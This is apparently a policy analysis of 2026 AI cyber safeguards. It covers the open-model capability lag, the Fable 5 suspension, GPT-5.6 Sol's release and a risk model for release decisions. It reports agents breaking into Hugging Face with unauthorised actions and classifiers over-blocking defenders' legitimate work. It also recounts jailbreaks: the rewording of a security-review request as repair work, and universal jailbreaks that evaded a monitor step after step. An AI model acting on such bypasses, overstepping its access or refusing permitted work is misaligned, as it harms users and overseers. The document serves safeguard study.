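| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was far behind the other models at building exploits but close to them on science questions. The science scores are close partly because every model was near the maximum, and answering exam questions is very different from helping someone in a laboratory. Still, if an open model knows nearly as much biology as a closed one, keeping a novice away from the closed one may prevent less harm than the cyber results suggest.

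### Four to seven months

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. It estimated that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. The institute had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

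The shorter figures come from 70 narrow tasks that each test a particular skill, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to Opus 4.6's.

In the simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack, the open models were further behind. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for cyber even then, so it must have trailed the best ones by more than seven months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, sees this as typical of open models, which can look very strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.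 The institute treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. If Clark is right, though, the longer lag is the better guide to real attacks, which resemble the networks more than the narrow tasks.

Open models are also cheaper, which partly makes up for their lower ability. At advertised prices, a long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds, not on those where every run stalls at the same step.

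The institute warns against applying its estimate beyond cyber. It has published no similar figure for biology, chemistry or persuasion, and CAISI's mixed test scores suggest that the lag could vary widely between fields.

### How much delay remains

A safeguard on a leading model can delay misuse only until the first of three events: someone breaks the safeguard and keeps the jailbreak working, another company releases an equally capable closed model with weak protection, or an open model catches up. Open models take 4 to 7 months to catch up, so that is the longest a safeguard on a leading cyber model could be expected to delay misuse if that lag stays the same.

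Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, with some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. If open models kept to the same lag behind closed ones, they would match those two between August and November 2026. AISI says its results can't be used to predict whether they will, because the comparison covered only closed models released up to February. Kimi K3 came out three months after the April models, too early to settle the question. Repeating the comparison with open models released in the autumn would show whether the lag had grown.

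That delay may be enough for a software company to find and patch serious flaws in a widely used product, particularly if it gets early access to the closed model. It is probably too short for every hospital and small business to install the patches, and much too short for a government to pass a law. Cybersecurity therefore does have an adaptation buffer, but defenders have to use it immediately.

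A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in what the models can do. AISI's December 2025 report estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model can complete was doubling at least every eight months. If it doubled exactly every eight months, a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean that closed models could handle tasks about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as open models could. If it doubled every four months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2 to 3.4 times as long. Faster progress at the frontier makes safeguards on the newest models more important during the lag, and gives attackers more dangerous capabilities when the lag ends.

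### What attackers do after a refusal

All of this concerns what attackers could do. There is much less evidence about what they actually do when a model refuses.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These open models are good enough for the purpose, so better safeguards on closed image generators would probably prevent little of this material, although they would still keep those generators from adding to the supply.

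Defenders also switch models when safeguards block their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Claude to investigate, but the safeguards wrongly classified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News. This shows that a skilled team can change models quickly when it has to. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July letter that governments should not ban open weights, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

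Other people have kept using closed models despite the safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had found and banned accounts that used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. These users could have downloaded an open model instead, but they may have found Claude more useful or convenient, or not expected to be caught. We know about them only because Anthropic can see how people use its models. Someone who ran an open model at home with its refusals removed would leave no such record, so a list of detected cases will make closed models look more popular with attackers than they are.

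The most direct evidence would come from tracking what people do after a refusal or a ban. Police who seize an attacker's computer could record which models the person tried, in what order, and whether the project stalled or continued after each refusal. Companies that host open models could check, with suitable legal protection, whether users banned elsewhere soon appear on their services. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a natural experiment, and investigators could check whether offensive cyber work on hosted open models rose during the days it was unavailable.

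The timing of real attacks would also help. If safeguards merely move attackers to other closed models, attacks that depend on a new capability should begin soon after the first model with that capability appears. If the safeguards hold and open models aren't yet good enough, such attacks should stay rare for several months, then become more common once an open model catches up. Investigators would need to identify the model behind each attack, or at least show that older tools could not have produced it. They would also need to allow for attackers who take months to learn to use a new model.

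An experiment could separate what attackers can do with each model from which model they choose. Researchers would give teams of professional hackers the same simulated network, with realistic defences and alarms. Some teams could use only a well-protected closed model, some only an open model without refusals, and some whichever models they liked. A final group would use an unprotected version of the closed model, to measure how much the safeguard limits attackers. If the open-model teams did nearly as well as that group, the safeguard would be preventing very little in this kind of attack. If they did much worse, and the teams that chose their own models did no better than the open-model teams, the safeguard would be preventing harm that attackers could not cause by switching models.

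## Two releases in 2026: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In the summer of 2026, two groups of testers each got past the cyber safeguards on a new model. Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find flaws in code that it had refused to review, and within days the US government forced the model off the market. The AI Security Institute (AISI) achieved a broader break of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, finding universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests, and OpenAI then released the model to the public.

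The government also held Sol back, but only briefly and before its public release. How far the testers got doesn't justify treating the two models so differently, though there may be another good reason.

### Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic developed Fable 5 from Mythos, a model that could find previously unknown software flaws and combine them into complete attacks on its own. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that in April Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 American companies, including Amazon, and later to about 40 more, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June, its safeguards had to prevent the public from using abilities that the company considered too dangerous for general use.

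According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate and fix jailbreaks.

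AISI had broken every system it tested up to December 2025, so Fable 5 may have been the first it didn't break. But Anthropic didn't say how many of the hours were AISI's or what AISI's team could see of the safeguards.

Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic disputed the claim. In a statement on 12 June, the company described all the potential jailbreaks it had received as harmless or minor. In their public accounts of what happened next, officials refer to Amazon's finding, not the hacker's.

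Most of what is public about Amazon's test comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the researchers' report. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), she wrote that the researchers used open-source programs with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they reworded the request as ordinary repair work, it complied. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

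Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies, which it doesn't name, called officials that evening and the next morning.

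### Friday 12 June

The government and Anthropic give different accounts of that Friday. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours, starting early in the day, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

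Nobody disputes that Anthropic kept Fable 5 running until the order came, or that it thought the bypass was minor. It could hardly have built a fix in 90 minutes, since the classifier it eventually deployed took more than two weeks. Its practical choice that afternoon was whether to suspend the model while engineers worked on a fix.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone.

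### The government's reasons

Officials gave Axios two main reasons. The first was the strength of the underlying model. An official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration before release. The second was Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had been overconfident, and that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

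These reasons fit together fairly well. If a model is more dangerous than any other without its safeguards, a government might not want to wait for proof that a small gap in them leads to a large one, particularly when the developer won't pause to investigate.

However, the directive gave no specific details of the concern, and Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. That would have been a strong reason to act quickly, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

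It is also unclear how much the jailbreak influenced the decision. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off the company's access when asked. If this account is right, Amazon's report may have triggered the controls without being the main reason for them.

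Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the administration had labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export controls. But Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

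An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that the company doesn't share the details. A source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5, but we don't know whether they had asked it to test the model.

### What the bypass opened

Anthropic argued in its defence that the technique gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had completed the same tasks in its tests.

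About 100 security professionals, from companies including Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They wrote that other models could already review code in the same way and that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that a less capable Claude model had carried out a ransomware attack for him in a demonstration. Moussouris thought Fable 5 had done exactly what defenders need, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

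She is a critic with relevant experience, including government advisory roles on cybersecurity, but she saw the report because Anthropic showed it to her. Her argument is also awkward for the company, because if repairing code always involves finding its flaws, the technique should work on far more than the programs Amazon tried. If someone asked Fable 5 to repair a program with a deeply hidden flaw, it might find a flaw that GPT-5.5 would miss.

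Anthropic's comparison doesn't settle this, because it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. On 12 June, Anthropic had called these "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". That description doesn't fit the planted flaws well, because they were in new code and no model could have remembered them from its training. But if the comparison covered the whole report, weaker models found those too. Nobody has published a test of the technique on harder code, with flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. If Fable 5 had found such flaws under its June safeguards, the government would have been right to worry, even though Amazon's examples were harmless. Anthropic would have been right that the bypass was minor if the classifiers had intervened or the model had found no more than its rivals.

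The administration seems to have believed the more alarming account of Amazon's unpublished report. Axios's sources said the report showed access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security, while Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

### The terms of the return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer has managed to build. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day. CyberScoop attributed the return to an agreement with the Commerce Department that involved new guardrails and classifiers.

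The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and hands blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, the company says, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic has apparently managed to block the technique, but the classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging, so she was right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Users had found the model too restrictive even before the change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris wrote about the subject again in July, in a post titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

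The 99% figure is for a known technique, and we don't know how many rewordings Anthropic tried. That matters more than usual because the original bypass was little more than a rewording.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has apparently not published its own results. If Anthropic's report is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the suspension. The case for the suspension would then depend on what this one technique could do, because it would be hard to argue that the safeguards were weak in general.

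### GPT-5.6 Sol: preview and release

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 Sol while Fable 5 was still offline. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, reported on 29 June that OpenAI had limited access to a small vetted group at the government's request. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* says the restriction was meant to allow time for capability assessments. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July.

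OpenAI rated Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below its top rating of "Critical". AISI tested Sol on a simulated corporate network. Sol completed the 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would favour Sol by this much about one time in 29. Sol never completed the attack on another network, which had more security measures. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks once inside them.

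OpenAI added a new safeguard to Sol. When patterns in the model's activations suggest that it is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. This safeguard works alongside a two-stage monitor like the one on GPT-5.5. On a deliberately difficult set of high-risk examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber examples.

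Even with a catch rate of 80.6%, the monitor would let a task with three high-risk steps through less than 1% of the time if its misses were independent. AISI's team got through much longer tasks, so the right disguise must make the monitor miss one step after another. Some of the team's universal jailbreaks let the model work as an agent to find flaws and build exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive skill.

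This was the kind of failure OpenAI most wanted to prevent. OpenAI says in the system card that it worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. By that reasoning, OpenAI would presumably have given Amazon's finding about Fable 5 low priority.

OpenAI replied that AISI's team could see inside the safeguards in a way no real attacker could. This is a good reason to think outsiders would need longer to find such a jailbreak. It matters much less if a jailbreak leaks, because anyone could copy the finished jailbreak without seeing inside the safeguards.

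The company was also more cautious in describing its fixes for AISI's jailbreaks. It said it had dealt with all of the private red-teaming firms' findings before launch, but said only that it had worked to block the jailbreaks AISI found.

OpenAI's system card for the preview included none of this. Its section on safeguards reported the company's automated search, in which the best attack ended with a success rate of zero, and then described the rules for suspending accounts. AISI may not have finished testing by then, but the first card still gave a much better impression of Sol's safeguards than the second card supports.

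The monitor's scores changed little between the two cards. Its overall catch rate for cyber fell from 81.6% to 80.6%, while the rate for users' requests alone rose from 71.6% to 74.9%. The repairs seem to have dealt with particular attacks without making the monitor better at recognising dangerous cyber requests in general, although these examples did not test jailbreaks.

OpenAI justified releasing Sol with imperfect safeguards by arguing that the model is better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, so wide access helps defenders more than attackers for now. The disasters OpenAI prepares for are intrusions into industrial control systems, self-spreading attacks on widely used software and multi-billion-dollar bank thefts. It thinks that, even with Sol's help, attackers still lack much of the skill, equipment and money these would take, especially against well-defended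 targets. It also blocks about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity on Sol as on earlier models, and uses the same kinds of identity checks and account reviews as for GPT-5.5.

### Which differences could justify the outcomes

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who got through | Amazon researchers | AISI |
| What they got | Software flaws and one demonstration of an attack | Forbidden cyber help in general, including in long tasks |
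| Help from the developer | None reported | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording and classifier labels |
| Gain for an attacker | None, according to Anthropic | Close to the model's full cyber ability |
| When the public got the model | Before the finding reached the government | After OpenAI had worked on repairs |
| Repair | Classifier aimed at the technique, 18 days after the order | Fixes for the specific jailbreaks, before general release |
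| Outcome | Offline from 12 June to 1 July | Limited preview, then general release on 9 July |

The breadth of the jailbreaks counts against the government's position. AISI's jailbreaks unlocked much more than Amazon's did, and they would almost certainly score higher for scope on either of the draft severity scales.

The capability an attacker would gain is also a reason to be stricter with Sol than with Fable 5, unless Amazon's technique could do more than it showed. A jailbreak that leaves Sol's skills intact gives an attacker a model that finished a simulated network attack far more often than its predecessor. But Fable 5's underlying model is stronger than Sol. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, and Sol has completed only one. A full break of Fable 5 would therefore probably have been worse than a full break of Sol, so a government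 that cared mainly about the worst case could reasonably be stricter with Fable 5. By June, however, thousands of hours of testing had failed to produce a full break of Fable 5, while AISI produced one for Sol in every round.

Fewer people could have found the attack on Sol, which does count in its favour. AISI's team needed specialist skill and inside information, whereas a programmer could have stumbled on Amazon's technique against Fable 5 by asking for help in the usual way. If both techniques had unlocked the same capabilities, Amazon's would have been more urgent to fix.

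The best defence of the different outcomes is that OpenAI could work on its safeguards while only a few vetted organisations had the model. By 12 June, Fable 5 was already "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", in Anthropic's words, and anyone who knew the technique could use it until the company blocked it. On this view, the government wanted the same thing in both cases, a known flaw fixed before the public had the model, but Anthropic declined to take Fable 5 down while it worked on the repair.

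The argument is weaker than it looks, because the repairs differ in what they still allow. AISI expects more jailbreaks like the ones it found in Sol, and those could again be universal. Anthropic also expects more jailbreaks of Fable 5, but says the ones reported by 30 June were all minor. If the aim was to keep serious cyber help from the public, what attackers could still do after the repair should have counted for more than whether the developer had blocked the latest jailbreak.

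Timing also can't explain why the order was so broad. Anthropic objected that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design the powers behind it for AI systems that people use over the internet. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

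### What the record cannot show

The biggest gap in the public record concerns the government. It has not published a technical assessment of Amazon's finding, or said whether it knew of AISI's jailbreaks when OpenAI released Sol or set any conditions for that release. The two decisions might follow from one standard if officials had seen AISI's results and judged the repairs good enough. But if they had considered only Sol's capabilities, and not how easily someone could bypass its safeguards, they would have held Anthropic to a test they never applied to OpenAI.

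We also can't tell from AISI's work which model was better protected. AISI attacked both before release and, judging by the companies' reports, found universal jailbreaks only for Sol. That would be strong evidence for Fable 5's safeguards if we knew that AISI had similar time and access for each model. But only OpenAI described AISI's access in detail, and neither company published how many hours AISI spent.

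Later tests also haven't shown which model has stronger safeguards, since FAR.AI's static attacks in July found no universal jailbreak for either Fable 5 or Sol. In August, OpenAI released updated GPT-5.6 models with the same safeguards, so any weakness AISI expected to find in July may well remain.

CAISI is best placed to fill some of these gaps, since it has reportedly tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair. It could run Amazon's technique against the June version on difficult code with newly planted flaws, then compare the results with those from GPT-5.5 and from Mythos 5 without safeguards. It could publish how many flaws each model found without describing the flaws or the prompts. A result close to Mythos 5's would support the decision of 12 June, while one close to GPT-5.5's would mean the government had withdrawn a model over help that anyone could already get.

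## What a red-team result should decide before a release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests, and OpenAI's own rules allowed it to. People who disagree about how well safeguards hold also disagree about how such a result should affect a release. A rule against releasing any model whose safeguards testers have broken would stop nearly every release if skilled attackers always get through. But if a developer may release whatever it judges safe enough, the red team's findings may have no effect on the decision.

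### What the rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a model rated "High" for cyber or for biology and chemistry, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework gives no number for this, leaving staff to choose a measure and a passing mark for each safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

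A successful jailbreak doesn't automatically stop a release under these rules. For each known route to severe harm, OpenAI needs at least one good argument that it has dealt with the risk. It can argue that users can't get harmful help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access to the model won't misuse it. AISI's jailbreaks of Sol weakened the first argument, but OpenAI could still rely on the other two.

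OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the group and can overrule it. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Outside testers may supply evidence but have no vote.

The group also considers what other companies have released. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A safeguard that failed OpenAI's requirements could therefore pass later without any improvement.

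Anthropic's 2025 standard for Claude Opus 4 was similarly general and gave no number of hours or attempts. Anthropic replaced that version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, so the earlier wording shows only how the company framed such a requirement when it first had to meet one.

Google DeepMind's approach uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. In one, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In the other, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough but argues that its safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. A jailbreak undermines only the argument about safeguards. "Tolerably low" also leaves as much room for judgement as OpenAI's wording does.

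European rules also seem to leave the first judgement to the developer, at least as OpenAI applies them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices align with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and with a Californian law. It includes a step for determining whether a risk is acceptable, with tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is a notable addition because OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework.

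The US executive order of 2 June 2026 is more about what models can do than how well their safeguards work. It requires agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capability and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model", according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* by the law firm Taft. The National Security Agency administers the tests, according to another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026). Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and CAISI's existing testing agreements with developers are also voluntary (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Ten days after the order, the government nevertheless used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline.

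### Turning attackers' effort into risk

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers decide what a safeguard must achieve before they collect evidence. For example, a developer that forbids using its model for cyberattacks would require its safeguards to prevent that use, and would describe the attackers it has in mind. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work and plans regular reassessments. Outsiders should produce some of the evidence or check it. Finally, the developer explains why the evidence and the plan are enough. The document also suggests letting outsiders criticise this explanation and publishing a version of it.

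The order of these steps matters because a company that has promised its safeguards will withstand 40 hours of expert attack can't easily decide afterwards that 10 hours was good enough. But AISI lets the developer set the requirement, so a company could follow every step and still set it too low.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included AISI researchers, shows how a developer could derive the requirement from a limit on risk. In its example, a hypothetical developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how many each tester gets the model to answer as the hours pass.

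This test accounts for bans, unlike most red-teaming. The developer leaves the testers' accounts open, but tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time an attacker would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. This answers much of the objection that expert hours leave out bans, one of the most important safeguards.

The developer then estimates expected harm per year as

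a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The risk added by a release is the difference between this figure with the protected model and without any model.

Safeguards reduce the risk by making attacks take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 60, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 100 answers by 80%. The extra 40 days would do very little to stop attackers who were all prepared to spend a year.

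The red team keeps working after release, and may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them, as a real attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month would be enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because the attackers' projects were slow.

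They chose the month arbitrarily and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They assume that the attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who need at least two weeks. They acknowledge that the approach is hard to use when a few requests could cause serious harm, or when an attacker could finish before the developer could respond. Both problems are likely to be common in cybersecurity.

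### An invented release

A simpler calculation shows what a company would need to know before releasing a model that could help with biological weapons. Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to misuse the model, and one in ten of them has the skill and patience to find a universal jailbreak. The company catches 70% of those people while they search. Each project needs 60 days of help, but the company repairs every jailbreak 30 days after its first use, so an attacker has to find two and avoid detection both times.

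The number of people who get all the help they need is 200 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.8 a year.

Suppose the help raises each person's chance of carrying out an attack from 0.1% to 1.1%. The release would then add 0.018 attacks a year, or about one every 56 years, compared with two a year if the model had no safeguards. If the company's limit is one additional attack every 40 years, it can release the model. That limit allows up to 2.5 completed projects a year.

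The table shows how many projects attackers would complete each year if one input were twice as good or twice as bad for the company.

| Input | Assumed value | Twice as good | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 100 attempts: 0.9 | 400 attempts: 3.6 |
| Share able to find a jailbreak | 10% | 5%: 0.9 | 20%: 3.6 |
| Share who escape detection in each search | 30% | 15%: 0.45 | 60%: 7.2 |
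| Days to repair | 30 | 15 days: 0.16 | 60 days: 6 |

Halving the repair time helps most, because attackers then need four jailbreaks and have to avoid detection each time. But faster repairs help in this example only because the company catches people while they search for jailbreaks. Losing the monitoring would be worse than losing the repairs. If the company caught nobody, 20 people a year would complete their projects however quickly it made repairs, compared with six if it caught people at the assumed rate but never repaired anything.

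The calculation probably also overstates the benefit of fast repairs. People who escape detection once are likely to be more careful than average. If the company caught only 35% of them in each later search, 3.9 people a year would finish, which is over the limit. Halving the repair time would reduce that to about 1.6, a much smaller improvement than in the table. The 30 days must also include the time the company takes to notice the jailbreak.

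A red team can help estimate what share of attackers could find a jailbreak, although the company also has to judge how long real attackers would persist. Testers can estimate the detection rate if the company lets its monitors and account reviewers respond to the tests. The company can measure its repair time by practising repairs, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. OpenAI gave such drills a lower priority in 2025 in favour of continuous red-teaming, though it still lists the time it takes to repair a known jailbreak as a possible measure.

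A red team cannot measure how many attempts there will be each year. Records of banned accounts help, but they leave out people the company missed or who went elsewhere, and police and intelligence agencies see only some of those people. In this example, the model passes with 270 attempts a year and fails with 280, a difference nobody could measure. If the number could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, the release might add anywhere from one attack every 556 years to one every five or six years.

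The company can be more confident about the relative benefit of its safeguards. They reduce the number of completed projects by a factor of about 111, whether there are 20 attempts or 2,000. That figure is useful for comparing two sets of safeguards, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release the model.

It would be better for the company to report the range and state which assumptions the decision depends on than to make every input in the table twice as bad out of caution. With those inputs, it would expect 48 completed projects a year instead of 1.8, and would probably never release anything. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative could "cry wolf".

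By contrast, a cyberattack that needed only five days of help would take just one jailbreak, so six people a year would succeed whether repairs took 15 days or 30. Repairs would help only if the company finished them in less than five days. Otherwise, it would have to make jailbreaks harder to find, catch more attackers during the search or limit who could use the model.

### Choosing a response

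When testers break a safeguard, the developer has options besides releasing or cancelling the model. The right response depends on which of these inputs the developer can improve.

A delay improves none of them unless the developer uses the time to strengthen safeguards or lets defenders use the model to fix their software. The benefit shrinks as other models catch up, and open-weight models recently took 4 to 7 months to do so in cyber capabilities. Meanwhile, legitimate customers have to wait.

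Repairing a weakness reduces the share of attackers who can find a jailbreak, but measuring the reduction requires a new attack. Developers should also have to give the final testers the version they intend to release. AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 because of a configuration problem, which this rule would have required OpenAI to fix before launch.

In a limited preview, the developer first gives the model to a small group of customers. This sharply reduces the number of attempted attacks and lets the developer find false positives before they affect everyone. But customers such as banks and security companies have little reason to attack the safeguards, so a month without incidents is weak evidence about what criminals could do. A developer that moves from a preview to general release needs new evidence about how well the safeguards resist attack.

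Vetted access can continue after the preview. The public gets a restricted service, while approved customers can do more sensitive work. This suits dual-use cybersecurity work well. It can fail if an attacker steals an approved account or works for an approved company. Small organisations that can't easily prove their identity may also go without help they need.

The developer can also block more requests in one risk area, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. This makes most sense as a temporary measure while the developer builds a more precise safeguard.

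If testers find a jailbreak that anyone could copy and that makes the model give dangerous help across a whole subject area, the developer should hold the release or block that area until it has repaired the weakness and retested the model. The developer can reasonably release the model first and repair the weakness afterwards if the jailbreak took weeks to find and helps with one minor task.

### GPT-6 Astra's restricted release

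OpenAI combined several of these responses for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

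The 2025 framework is stricter than that. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. Whether this complied depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and on when OpenAI specified the new safeguards.

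Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was a few weeks late because OpenAI had paused work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents took unauthorised actions themselves, which is a different problem from a user persuading a model to help with a crime, so the delay was not simply a response to a broken misuse safeguard.

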